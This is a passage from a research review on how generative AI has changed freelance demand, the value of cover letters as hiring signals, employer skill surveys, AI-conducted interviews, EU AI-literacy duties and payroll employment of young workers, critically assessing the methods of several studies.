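After ChatGPT's release, the number of contracts in translation, the most exposed category, fell by about 7% relative to a category with no exposure. The combined contribution of self-description, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8%, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. In the last four quarters, the combined contribution fell by 10.1% and that of price rose by 1.8%. Siddiq and Zhang conclude that human capital came to matter less to clients and price more.

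Siddiq and Zhang's figures are weak evidence that profiles have lost importance, because they average Shapley values, which show how far a group of information moves the prediction above or below the average. Suppose a strong profile adds 0.5 to one translator's predicted demand and a weak profile takes 0.1 from another's, so the average contribution is +0.2. If demand for all translators then drops by 0.1, the contributions become +0.4 and −0.2, and the average falls to +0.1. By Siddiq and Zhang's measure, profiles have lost importance. But the translator with the strong profile is still 0.6 ahead of the other, so clients care about the difference as much as before.

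The model can use the text of a profile, but not an hourly rate, to identify a translator. When demand for translation falls, most of the fall therefore has to appear in the contributions of the text. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the four contributions must together fall by about as much as demand does, and they base their argument on how that fall is divided among them.

Their second test, which is closer to the question, split freelancers into halves by profile strength before ChatGPT and compared the number of contracts each half got. The stronger half's lead shrank by 6.2% more in the most exposed category than in an unexposed one, and by 10.3% more in the last four quarters. Demand also moved towards freelancers with lower rates, but this result is statistically significant only in the last four quarters.

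The way Siddiq and Zhang measure demand can also produce such a result. They use the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts, because in half of all quarters a freelancer has none. Suppose a strong freelancer drops from 9 contracts to 6 and a weak one from 3 to 2. Both lose a third, but on the logarithmic scale the first loses 0.36 and the second 0.29. The gap narrows by 0.07, close to their main estimate of 0.064. An equal percentage loss for everyone in exposed categories would therefore look like commoditisation. The same applies to the result for price, since freelancers with higher rates also had more contracts before ChatGPT.

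The profiles were also collected on a single day in March 2026, so freelancers who had closed their accounts by then are missing. Still, the study shows that the loss of contracts in exposed categories was growing more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Hui and colleagues' finding that top freelancers lost the most gives some independent support for commoditisation, but the question remains open.

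### Scoring letters for coding jobs

Programmers on Freelancer.com sell code, so clients have little reason to value their prose for its own sake. If clients preferred applicants with well-written letters, they must have treated the letters as evidence of something else. Galdin and Silbert studied 61,000 advertisements for small coding jobs, with budgets of $30 to $250, from January 2021 to July 2024. About 212,000 freelancers sent 2.7 million applications for these jobs.

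They needed a measure of tailoring that a person could have applied by hand. They gave a language model from Meta each advertisement and letter and had it answer nine questions with 0, 1 or 2. Five questions concern tailoring, for example whether the freelancer has clearly read the details and understands how complex the task is. The other four concern general quality: relevant skills, evidence of experience, clear English and a professional tone. The tailoring answers count double, and the total is rescaled to run from 0 to 18:

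score = (18 ÷ 28) × (2 × tailoring points + general points)

If a letter differs by less than 4% from another letter by the same freelancer, it gets no points for tailoring. An otherwise flawless letter that a freelancer pastes into every application therefore scores (18 ÷ 28) × 8, or 5.1, just below the pre-ChatGPT average of 5.2. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

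Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between a freelancer's first click on the advertisement and the arrival of the application. They discarded times under 4 seconds or over 12 minutes, along with other invalid records, which left about 70% of applications. Before ChatGPT, the average time was about a minute and a half, and half of the freelancers needed 42 seconds or less. Spence's theory relies on signals that take effort to produce, and these applications took very little, but the letters were also only about 90 words long.

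When the same freelancer spent twice as long on an application, the letter's score rose by about 0.4 points on average. Among hired freelancers, each extra point was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of completing the job with a five-star rating. This link was much weaker when Galdin and Silbert controlled for the time spent and for the price, reputation and other information visible to clients, while the time itself predicted good ratings. Their explanation is that able and interested freelancers put more effort into an application, and that clients could see this only through the letter.

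### What a tailored letter was worth

Galdin and Silbert estimated how the chance of getting the job depends on the letter's score, the price, the freelancer's reputation and country, and how soon the freelancer applied. They included only applications that the client had probably looked at, judging by clicks. An applicant whose letter scored one standard deviation higher was as likely to get the job as an otherwise identical applicant who asked for $25.67 less. That is a large difference for jobs that paid $113 on average.

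They repeated the calculation for advertisements placed after 26 March 2024, when language models were in wide use. Freelancer.com had also introduced a tool in April 2023 that wrote a letter at the click of a button.

| | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of letters | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average time per application | 1.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Value of one extra point | $9.20 | $3.30 |
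| Value of one standard deviation | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Extra chance of a five-star rating per point | 1.7 percentage points | about zero |

The value of one point fell by nearly two-thirds, but the value of one standard deviation fell by only 42%, because scores had become more spread out. Many freelancers now sent excellent letters, while others still pasted the same one into every application. Clients could still tell letters apart and gave good ones some weight. But among the freelancers they hired, better letters were no longer associated with better work, as Spence's theory predicts when a signal becomes easy for everyone to produce.

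This happened because clients could no longer infer from a letter how much time a freelancer had spent on it. Letters produced with the platform's tool scored 11.9 on average, and those that had taken longer scored lower. The time a freelancer spent still predicted a good rating almost as well as before.

A second study of the same platform, by Cui, Dias and Ye, found a similar decline in the link between tailoring and hiring by counting shared keywords, with no language model as judge. This weakens the objection that the first study's result came from using Meta's model to grade the letters. In the Dutch experiments by Abbas Nejad and colleagues, ChatGPT favoured letters it had helped to write. If Meta's model has a similar bias, some letters since 2023 have scored well without seeming any better to clients, and the link between score and hiring would weaken even if clients valued real tailoring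 as much as ever.

The timing also supports Galdin and Silbert. Before ChatGPT, three extra points raised an applicant's chance of getting the job by 30% to 40%. That advantage began to shrink soon after November 2022 and fell to about 10% after the platform introduced its tool.

### A simulated market without letters

The records do not show whether clients hired worse programmers as a result, because nobody can observe ability directly. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a mathematical model of the market before ChatGPT. In the model, each freelancer has an ability and a cost, which is the lowest payment they would accept for the job. Freelancers choose a price and how much effort to put into the letter, and more able freelancers find that effort less of a burden. Clients guess a freelancer's ability from the letter, the price and a few facts such as reputation. Galdin and Silbert then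 took the prices real freelancers chose and the time they spent on their letters, and worked out which abilities and costs would make those choices sensible.

According to these estimates, clients would pay $52 more for a freelancer whose ability is one standard deviation higher. A letter's score has a correlation of 0.55 with the freelancer's ability, while reputation, country and arrival time together account for only about 3% of the differences in ability. More able freelancers also tend to have slightly higher costs, perhaps because they have better-paid alternatives.

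Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market with letters that reveal nothing. Clients in the simulation hire the ablest fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed these two figures in real hiring. They are the model's answer to what would happen if language models destroyed the signal completely and changed nothing else. The effect also depends on cost:

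| Simulated change in the chance of being hired | Lowest-cost fifth | Highest-cost fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Ablest fifth | −14.9% | −24.1% |
| Least able fifth | +13.8% | +38.6% |

Able but expensive freelancers suffer most, because they can no longer show that they are worth the money and cannot afford to cut their prices. The simulated winning price falls by 5%. Freelancers as a group lose 4% of their gains from the market, even though they no longer spend time on letters. Clients gain less than 1%, because lower prices more than make up for the weaker work.

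The simulation probably overstates the damage to the real market. Real letters kept more than half of their value to clients in 2024, while the simulated ones are worthless. Simulated clients also cannot do anything new, such as asking applicants a technical question by private message. And because ability in the model is inferred mainly from the effort behind a letter, the simulated clients inevitably become worse at judging ability when letters stop working.

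The changes Galdin and Silbert could observe were modest. Between the two periods, the share of advertisements that led to a hire fell by about 3%, and the share of jobs that freelancers completed by about 1%. The average winning price fell by 4.6%, close to the simulated figure, but the average of all asking prices fell by almost as much. Applications per advertisement more than doubled, from 29 to 63, so each application was less than half as likely to succeed as before.

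### Who gained from the letter tool

Freelancer.com gave its letter tool only to members on its more expensive plans, so researchers can compare freelancers who had it with those who did not. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) uses 5.8 million applications for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs from January to September 2023. It measures tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shares with the advertisement. This measure is cruder than Galdin and Silbert's questions, since a freelancer can score well by repeating the client's phrases, but before the tool arrived it also predicted who got the job.

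Freelancers used the tool for about 17% of all cover letters. Access to it raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using it raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. Freelancers who had written poorly tailored letters gained the most. On this platform a callback is a private message from the client, and access seemed to raise the chance of one by 0.38 percentage points, or 5.2%. If the whole gain went to letters written with the tool, those letters' chance of a callback rose from about 7.4% to 10.6%.

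The callback result is fragile. Members with access sent 19 applications per active week and those without it sent 2, so the two groups were very different to begin with. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 only a month before the tool appeared, and the groups may have adopted GPT-4 at different rates. Cui and colleagues tested how much the groups' trends could have differed for other reasons before the results disappeared. The gain in tailoring held up but the gain in callbacks did not, so they call the callback result suggestive.

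The change in how clients responded to the letters is much clearer. Before the tool, one standard deviation more tailoring was associated with a callback chance about 0.5 percentage points higher. Afterwards the advantage fell 52%, to 0.24 points, and tailoring was no longer linked to job offers. Both findings can hold because an individual applicant can still gain from a better letter while few competitors have one, but each letter improved this way gives clients another reason to distrust the rest.

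Clients also discounted letters from freelancers who had not used the tool. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 36% for these letters, compared with 70% for letters written with the tool. Cui and colleagues interpret this as a general loss of trust, which would penalise people who still write their own letters. Part of the fall may instead be because some of these freelancers used ChatGPT, which the platform has no record of. The link fell by 51% among clients who had hired on the platform before and by 28% among new ones.

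The 52% probably understates the full effect of language models. The study begins in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, and Galdin and Silbert estimate that letters had already started to lose value by then.

Clients relied more on reputation instead. The link between a freelancer's reputation score and callbacks became 22% stronger, while the influence of price hardly changed. Siddiq and Zhang report the opposite for Upwork, where reputation seems to matter less and price more. The studies cover different kinds of work, and clients may have changed their behaviour since September 2023, when Cui and colleagues' data end. But Cui and colleagues measure directly how callbacks vary with reputation, while Siddiq and Zhang's main figure partly reflects falling demand for whole categories of work. The platform in Cui and colleagues' study also uses the reputation score to rank applications,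 so clients who read only the top of the list would produce the same pattern without valuing reputation any more than before.

A shift towards reputation favours freelancers who already have reviews. Newcomers have none, and a good letter was one of the few ways they could stand out. Across the market as a whole, clients contacted applicants, hired and received finished work as often in those months as before, and prices stayed the same.

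Editing the tool's draft may still help a freelancer win work. Freelancers submitted more than three-quarters of the tool's letters within a minute of generating them. When the same freelancer spent about three minutes longer on a draft, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, against an average of 0.44%. Cui and colleagues warn that freelancers may take more care over jobs that suit them. Galdin and Silbert found that when freelancers used the tool, letters that took more time scored lower on how closely they followed the advertisement. If both results hold, the edits that win jobs do something other than match the letter more closely to the advertisement. A freelancer might, for example, delete a paragraph that repeats the client's request and add a link to a similar project.

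### From freelance contracts to ordinary jobs

UCLA Anderson Review, a magazine of the business school where Siddiq and Zhang work, suggests that their findings would also apply to regular employees, citing staffing decisions at Amazon, Salesforce and JPMorgan Chase. But companies can cut staff for many reasons, and a cut does not show that they have stopped caring about the skills of those who remain.

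Data from freelance platforms probably overstate the effect of generative AI on employees who write. A client can stop hiring freelance writers at once, with no contract to end and nobody to retrain, while an employee who writes usually has other tasks. The fall in writing advertisements was large for jobs of up to three weeks but too small to detect for jobs of several months. This also suggests a smaller effect on employees, since most ordinary jobs last much longer.

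Some of the lost freelance work may have gone to employees. If an agency's marketing assistant can now produce the property descriptions that the agency used to order from a freelancer, the platform loses a writing job while the agency's headcount stays the same. Platform studies don't capture this shift because they cover only the work that clients send out. They are better evidence that language models can replace a piece of writing than that employers need fewer people who write.

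Freelance clients can see the past jobs and ratings of anybody who has worked on the platform. An employer choosing among school leavers has no similar record, so Cui and colleagues expect losing the letter as evidence to do more harm there. The platform limited free members to 6 applications a month and members with the tool to 100. Ordinary applicants face no such limit, so a tool that writes letters in seconds could overwhelm an employer with them.

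A client with a $100 programming job will not hold two rounds of interviews, but an ordinary employer who plans to keep someone for years can justify them. For that employer, the application letter is only one step in a longer selection.

Applicants on freelance platforms differ too. Before ChatGPT, half of the applications for Galdin and Silbert's coding jobs came from India and Pakistan, and many of the clients were in the United States. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, AI made it easier to recognise experts among writers from countries where English is not the main language. The letters on Freelancer.com nevertheless lost much of their value, which suggests that any such benefit was small when applicants spent a minute on each letter. An applicant who spends an evening on a letter to one employer can include many more details that a model lacks, such as why she wants to leave her present job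 or what she noticed when she visited the shop. Nobody has yet measured, with real hires outside the platforms, whether such letters have lost as much value.

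## Employer surveys, company hiring rules and legal duties

Ordinary employers don't publish hiring records as complete as those of freelance platforms, so researchers often have to ask them what they look for. In the large surveys of 2026, American employers ranked communication at or near the top of the skills they want and the ability to use AI at the bottom. The surveys differ much more on how many jobs need AI skills, and few cover writing as a separate skill.

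### What employers rate highest

In August 2026 the polling company Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, which works on higher education and training, asked 2,500 people who make hiring decisions in the United States how important eight skills are in entry-level workers. In *Employers ranked AI tool skills last of 8 in a Gallup survey*, Lin (2026) reports that 83% called communication "very important" and 30% said the same of using AI tools effectively. Two other 2026 surveys also asked about eight skills. Strada Institute for the Future of Work's *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era* covers executives and senior talent managers. *Job Outlook 2026 Spring Update* (2026) is from the National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE), whose members recruit graduates.

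| Survey | Who answered | Communication | AI skills (last of eight in each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and Lumina, August 2026 | 2,500 US hiring decision-makers | 83% "very important" | 30% "very important" |
| Strada, spring 2026 | nearly 1,500 US executives | 4.3 out of 5 | 3.6 out of 5 |
| NACE, February to March 2026 | 185 US employers, half with more than 5,000 staff | over 90% "very" or "extremely" important | at most a quarter "very" or "extremely" important |

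Although AI skills rank low, 68% of employers in the Gallup survey said AI had affected the skills they look for in entry-level hires. Those who named AI skills mentioned writing good prompts and checking the output for accuracy, both of which are part of AI literacy. According to NPR's *Job hunting?* (2026), 83% of employers with 500 to 999 staff said AI had affected the skills they seek, compared with 42% of those with fewer than ten. The effect was greatest in information and finance, but employers in those sectors still valued communication and critical thinking above AI skills.

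The Graduate Management Admission Council, which runs the entrance exam for business schools, surveyed about 600 recruiters around the world. They currently rank communication as the most important skill, but HR Dive's *Which skills will matter most in the next five years* reports that they expect skills with AI tools and strategic thinking to matter most within five years.

### Why a rating is not a hiring decision

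An employer can call every skill "very important" without having to give up one to get another. These ratings are also a poor guide to which criterion decides between applicants. Suppose 100 people apply to the marketing agency, 90 of them communicate well enough, and 27 of those 90 can use a language model well. The agency may sincerely rate communication higher, but that criterion removes 10 applicants, and AI literacy then removes 63 of the rest.

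Recruiters can regard a skill as secondary and still use it to choose between otherwise equal candidates, so the ratings are compatible with Stephany and colleagues' finding that recruiters often preferred CVs with AI skills. The surveys are better evidence that employers still care about communication than that AI skills make little difference to an applicant.

"Communication" is also a much broader word than "writing". A recruitment expert quoted by Lin gives the example of a customer update that AI drafts in seconds. Somebody still has to notice that the draft gives an unconfirmed delivery date, work out whom to tell and explain the next steps. An employer who wants that person might tick "communication" even if a model writes every word and the employer no longer reads cover letters.

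### Written communication since 2022

Each year NACE gives employers a list of attributes, with written communication as a separate item, and asks which ones they look for on a graduate's CV. University careers offices republish the results, so the responses on written communication can be tracked from just before ChatGPT's release. The figures below come from Gray (2022), University of Pittsburgh's *The Key Attributes Employers Are Looking for on Graduates' Resumes* (2024) and Iowa State University's *What Employers Want*.

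| Attribute sought on CVs | Autumn 2022 | Autumn 2023 | Autumn 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | over 60% | nearly 90% | 88.3% |
| Teamwork | over 60% | nearly 80% | 81.0% |
| Written communication | at least 50% | at least two-thirds | 77.1% |

In 2024 written communication ranked third of 20 attributes, ahead of spoken communication (69.3%). Problem solving and teamwork also rose, so the increase for written communication doesn't show that ChatGPT made employers value writing more. Most of the increase came in a single year, perhaps because different employers answered or the same ones selected more attributes.

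The survey samples are small. PennWest's *Skills Employers Seek on a Resume* (2024) reports 237 respondents for autumn 2024, and only 19% of NACE's eligible members took part. With samples of about that size, a share of 77% has a margin of error of five or six percentage points, even if the respondents are typical. But the surveys would still have shown a collapse in employers' interest in writing, and they showed none by late 2024.

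By spring 2026 NACE had added one item to the list, "AI skills". Employers still most wanted to see teamwork, problem solving and communication, according to NACE's *The High-Impact Skills College Students Should Showcase on Their Resumes* (2026). In the spring survey, 59% preferred specific skills with examples, and 16% preferred specific skills without them. A language model can easily write plausible examples, so they help recruiters only if somebody checks them later.

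These answers seem to conflict with *Skill Deprioritization*, which found that exposed firms' advertisements for written communication fell by about a fifth relative to other firms'. Both can be right, because an employer may want evidence of writing skills from every graduate and still advertise fewer jobs that consist of writing reports.

### How many jobs require AI skills

NACE's most quoted result is that demand for AI skills in entry-level jobs nearly tripled in six months. Employers surveyed in August and September 2025 for NACE's *Job Outlook 2026* (2025) said that 13.3% of jobs required AI skills. In the spring 2026 survey, the figure was 35% of entry-level jobs.

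The share may not really have tripled, because the first figure seems to cover all jobs and the second only entry-level ones. The 35% is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey, in which only 28% of employers said they were looking for candidates with AI skills, 29% were unsure and the rest said no. If the 35% is a simple average over all employers, many who were unsure or said no must have jobs that require AI skills. It could instead be weighted by the number of jobs, so that a few very large employers dominate. Or it may cover only the employers who want AI skills, which would make the share across all employers about 10% (0.28 × 35%).

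The change in written job descriptions is more believable. The share of entry-level descriptions that include AI skills rose from 10.5% to 16.5%, according to NACE's *Ready or Reluctant?* (2026). This is still well above the share of all US advertisements on Indeed that mention AI, as expected for large firms recruiting graduates. If the 35% is roughly right, about half of the jobs that require AI skills don't mention them in the description, so counts of advertisements miss those jobs.

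Employers who want AI skills mostly want AI literacy. Among the 44 who answered the question, the most common requests included choosing a suitable tool and writing effective prompts. Nearly 60% of all employers surveyed said they give interns projects that use AI, so some may prefer teaching these skills to hiring for them. Students are less convinced that they need these skills. In NACE's 2026 student survey of about 1,860 graduating seniors, 40% thought AI skills would be very or extremely important in their careers, 31% thought they would matter little or not at all, and half were not building any.

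### Employers' own accounts of AI and hiring

More employers say AI has increased their entry-level hiring than say it has reduced it. In the Gallup survey, 34% reported an increase, 23% a decrease and 42% no effect. Strada's survey shows a more positive balance for 2025, with 46% reporting an increase and 13% a decrease (Kentucky Chamber, *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring*, 2026), but those percentages exclude employers who have not explored AI. The business-school recruiters, who were asked a blunter question, were more negative, and one in three said they were replacing entry-level roles with AI.

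The difference between 34 and 23 doesn't show that AI is creating entry-level jobs, because these are counts of employers, not jobs. If 34 firms each hire one more person because of AI and 23 firms each hire two fewer, the total falls by 12. This matters because AI has affected what large employers look for much more often than it has affected what small employers look for.

To answer, respondents also have to estimate how many people they would have hired without AI, which they can't observe. A software company that grew in the year it bought AI tools may credit the tools with its growth. A company that cut jobs may prefer to blame the economy, or to tell investors that AI was the reason. In Strada's survey, 33% of firms that named a factor that significantly reduced hiring put market or economic conditions first, and 16% put AI first.

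Managers can probably describe changes in daily work more reliably, because they see them directly. Strada found that 42% of employers had given entry-level staff more analytical work because of AI, and 41% had seen routine or administrative tasks shrink. A third said AI had reduced the foundational tasks that beginners build their skills on. This is a concern even in firms that are hiring more juniors, since someone who never drafts a report may find it harder to judge one.

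### What new graduates report

The HBO-Monitor surveys recent graduates of Dutch universities of applied sciences, who can report what their jobs demand without having a recruitment policy to defend. Maastricht University's *Since the advent of GenAI* summarises Barbara Belfi's analysis of the survey's results from 2004 to 2024. The required level of almost every skill rose until 2022. From 2023 it fell for computer skills, subject expertise, and working within budgets, schedules and guidelines, but stayed much more stable for collaboration and creativity.

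The pattern differs between occupations. The required level of computer use fell most sharply in healthcare and in business and administration. It also fell for scientists and engineers, but collaboration and creativity became more important for them. For computing specialists, computer use, collaboration and creativity all rose. Althoff and Reichardt's idea of simplification would explain much of this, since a nurse or administrator who can ask a model how to build a spreadsheet needs less computer skill, while the people who install and maintain the model need more. The decline in budgeting and scheduling also resembles the 23% relative fall in planning and scheduling that *Skill Deprioritization* found in American job advertisements.

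The university doesn't name writing among the skills in its results. It mentions writing only as a task that AI can now assist with, so the survey is no evidence that Dutch employers ask for less of it. The study also wasn't designed to show cause and effect. It covers two years after the break and has no comparison group. A similar decline would appear if graduates had to settle for less demanding jobs in 2023 and 2024, although the differences between occupations make it unlikely that this explains all of it. The Dutch results don't contradict NACE's, because an employer can require less computer skill and more AI literacy at the same time.

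### Company rules

Some technology companies have added AI to their staffing rules. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online-shop software company Shopify, published a staff memo requiring teams to show why AI could not do the work before asking for more people. The memo also made AI use part of performance reviews, which gives managers a reason to look for applicants who use AI.

Under a rule like this, if a manager can't make the case for another copywriter, the company never advertises the job, so a researcher who studies the wording of advertisements won't see the rule's effect. The memo doesn't include the number of requests Shopify refused, so it is evidence of a policy but not of a smaller headcount.

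Rules on AI use in job applications are harder to settle, even for a company that sells AI. Early in 2025 Anthropic asked applicants not to use AI assistants in their applications, partly because it wanted to see how they communicated without help. Its staff used AI at work all the time, and it did not claim that employees would have to write unaided. Later that year it relaxed the rule to let applicants use Claude to refine their CVs and letters, but not in live interviews unless the company allowed it.

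Bans are difficult to enforce. In NACE's spring 2026 survey, 43% of employers said they had detected AI-generated applications, though only 20% used any tool to detect AI in applications, tests or interviews. LeadDev's *Cover letters used to mean something* (2025) cites a survey by Greenhouse, a company that sells recruitment software, in which 91% of US hiring managers had caught or suspected applicants misrepresenting themselves with AI. That figure includes suspicions as well as confirmed cases. Recruiters in the Dutch experiments could not tell which letters ChatGPT had helped with.

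A ban on AI use that employers can't enforce mainly disadvantages the applicants who obey it. There may be many such applicants, since 54% of the graduating seniors in NACE's student survey said they had not used AI in their job search.

### What employers use instead of the letter

Employers already had other ways to judge applicants, most commonly interviews. In NACE's *Job Outlook 2025 Spring Update* (2025), 64% of employers said they practised skills-based hiring, which means choosing people more for demonstrated skills than for grades or degrees. Of those, 89% applied it in interviews and 62% when screening. Behavioural interviews, which ask for examples of what the applicant has done, were the most common method. Fewer than a quarter used a test they had designed themselves.

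LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, spoke to about a dozen technology recruiters, hiring managers and lawyers, who said cover letters had become nearly meaningless. They suggested coding tests, small work samples and links to public code. One manager asks applicants to describe how they sped up a particular database, believing that only someone who has done the work can answer. A current model can invent a convincing database project in seconds, though the question may have been a good filter in 2025. Take-home coding tests have the same weakness. For tasks that AI does well, employers probably have to supervise the test or ask follow-up questions in person.

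Recommendations work differently because someone other than the applicant signs them. In an experiment that the economist Judd Kessler describes in Knowledge at Wharton, he and Sara Heller gave randomly chosen young people a short letter of recommendation from their summer job supervisor. Employment in this group rose by 4.5% over the next year, and earnings by 4.9% over four years. Not everyone used the letter, and Kessler and Heller estimate that including it in an application raises employment and earnings by roughly 10% to 15%.

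Kessler argues that it doesn't matter whether the supervisor uses AI to write the letter, because its value lies in the supervisor's willingness to vouch for the worker. This seems right as long as employers can confirm who sent it. The experiment shows that recommendations help the workers who receive them, but not necessarily that employers end up with better staff. It also leaves out anyone who has never had a supervisor to ask.

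Kessler now relies more on personal contact when he hires research assistants, looking at who takes his course or comes to his office hours. In *AI killed the cover letter* (Gioino, 2026), he says that the best letters he has received in 15 years all came in the previous 12 months, and that they all refer to his research. Attending his course or office hours takes time that applicants could spend elsewhere, so it is a credible sign of interest. But it is easy for a student on the same campus and hard for one with an evening job, so it may reveal more about applicants' circumstances than about their ability.

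### Interviews conducted by AI

An employer with thousands of applicants can't interview them all unless software does it. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, tested AI interviews on nearly 37,000 applicants for one junior software job at micro1, a company that sells an AI interviewer. They randomly assigned 30% to ordinary screening, in which recruiters looked at a score based on the CV. They assigned the other 70% to the AI process, which included a video interview of up to 45 minutes and a short coding task. Recruiters read the AI's report and chose whom to advance.

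Thirty-five people from each group reached a final interview with humans who didn't know which group they came from. Of those the AI had interviewed, 19 (54%) passed, compared with 12 (34%) of the others. The standard error of the 20-point difference is 12 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +44 points, and the difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

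Aka and colleagues also looked up a sample of applicants on LinkedIn five months later. Among those who had passed the AI interview, 23% had found a new job elsewhere, compared with 18% of those with top CV scores, a statistically significant difference. This suggests that the AI interview picked out people whom other employers also wanted, or who were looking harder for work. Only 24% of the people invited to the AI interview completed it, and anyone who spends 45 minutes on one application is probably serious about finding a job. The interview may therefore have restored some of the effort that a cover letter used to require.

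Another finding is relevant to applicants' claims about their AI skills. The AI interviewer rated 21% of 720 candidates "not familiar" with at least one of the three required technologies in which they had claimed proficiency. The comparison assumes the AI's ratings are correct, but some may be wrong.

The study provides less evidence on whether AI interviews select better workers. It didn't measure job performance. Its main outcome is the result of another interview, and someone who talks well about code to a machine will probably also talk well about it to a person. The study compares AI interviews with CV screening, so it doesn't show how they would compare with human interviews at the same stage. Two authors are affiliated with micro1. The AI process also favoured younger applicants with less experience, which is good news for graduates with thin CVs but might reasonably worry older applicants.

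### The European duty on AI literacy

The European Union also has legal rules on AI literacy. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act originally required firms that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. An amending regulation changed this on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that firms must still take measures to support the development of AI literacy among employees and others who act on their behalf, but no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level.

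The duty covers people who already work for the firm, so it directly affects training. A Dutch agency that gives its marketing assistants a language model has to help them learn to use it sensibly. The agency doesn't have to test applicants or mention AI in its job advertisements, and it may hire someone who has never used a chatbot.

The duty could still affect hiring indirectly, because applicants who already know the tools need less training. This incentive was stronger under the old wording, when a firm might have wanted proof that every new employee was competent. Under the new wording, giving everyone a short course looks like an easier way to comply than hiring more selectively. European employers who ask for AI literacy in 2026 are therefore more likely to do so because the job requires it than because of the law.

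The Act affects selection more directly through its rules on high-risk systems, which include software that screens or evaluates job applicants. The amendment postponed these rules from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, an employer in the EU can replace the cover letter with an AI interviewer without having to meet the Act's main safeguards for such systems, although data protection and discrimination law already apply.

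## Employment records: whether headcount fell

Payroll and tax records show how many people were employed each month, often with each person's age, occupation and pay, whereas employers can only estimate what AI has done to their hiring. In a large sample of American payrolls, total employment was still growing in mid-2026, even in the occupations most exposed to AI, but the number of people in their early twenties in those occupations had fallen.

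### Young workers in American payrolls

The sample comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million US employees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers ranked occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores and divided them into fifths.

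| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | +10% |
| Whole sample | +6% |

The 19% gap comes from the top two rows. For every 100 young people in the more exposed occupations in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. If their employment had grown as fast as that of people the same age in less exposed occupations, there would have been 110, which makes 89 a 19% shortfall. Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the comparison group. If restaurants and care homes had been unusually short of staff in those years, the gap would have widened without any change in office work.

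Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured both hiring and departures and found that headcount fell because employers hired fewer young workers rather than dismissing more. Departures became less common after 2022, and among young workers they fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. California may be a partial exception, because Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence of more layoffs there among graduates in exposed jobs.

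Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but not in those where they mostly work through tasks with its help. The link between handing over tasks and falling employment was about a third as strong for people aged 26 to 30 and weaker still for older workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard this difference between occupations as their most direct evidence that AI is involved, since a general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce it.

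Base pay hardly changed and followed similar trends in occupations exposed and unexposed to AI, although Autor and Thompson's theory predicts that wages change when AI removes the hardest or the easiest part of a job. AI may have removed some of both kinds of work, or employers may be slow to change wages. The records also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

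### Interest rates, ageing and remote work

In *Looking for the Ladder*, two economists at Google, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), offer the main rival explanation, which is the rise in US interest rates. Their strongest argument is about timing. Nearly half of the fall in young people's employment in software engineering and customer service had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had opened ChatGPT's model to other companies' software only that March and did not release a business version until August. Few firms could have reorganised their work so quickly. Job advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI had peaked in March and April 2022, just as interest rates began to rise. About 38% of workers in those occupations are in information, finance and professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed, and Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that these sectors react most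 to the cost of borrowing.

They also point out that a narrow age band exaggerates any hiring freeze. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and hires and dismisses nobody for a year, it ends the year with no 22-year-olds, so the group aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by a quarter. The older groups are as large as before, because younger colleagues have aged into them. A freeze that applies equally to every age therefore looks like a loss of young workers.

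In reply, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, used estimates by Zens and colleagues of how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates. They found that occupations exposed to AI are less sensitive on average, while construction, for example, is very sensitive and has little exposure. In the August update, controlling for this sensitivity left the estimated loss in the most exposed fifth at 18 percentage points, relative to the least exposed fifth. But the sensitivity estimates come from before 2020 and mainly reflect goods-producing industries, so they may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected software companies and banks. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same work by Zens and colleagues to support their own argument, because it found that workers whose tasks are easy to automate suffer more when rates rise.

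Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond to the ageing explanation that exposed employers cut their hiring of young people by more than they needed to keep the number of young workers steady. They also found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where the ages at which new workers start vary less with exposure.

Their other argument is that the gap kept growing long after interest rates had peaked, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Iscenko and Curto Millet's reasoning about age bands weakens this argument. Suppose an occupation recruits 100 people aged 22 every year and nobody leaves before 26, so it employs 400 people aged 22 to 25. If recruitment drops permanently to 80 a year, the group shrinks to 380 after one year, then 360, 340 and 320. A single cut in 2022 would still be widening the gap in 2026. Real occupations adjust faster, because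 people join at different ages and change jobs. A cut caused by high interest rates should also have eased as rates came down. Still, the widening alone doesn't prove that employers were making new cuts.

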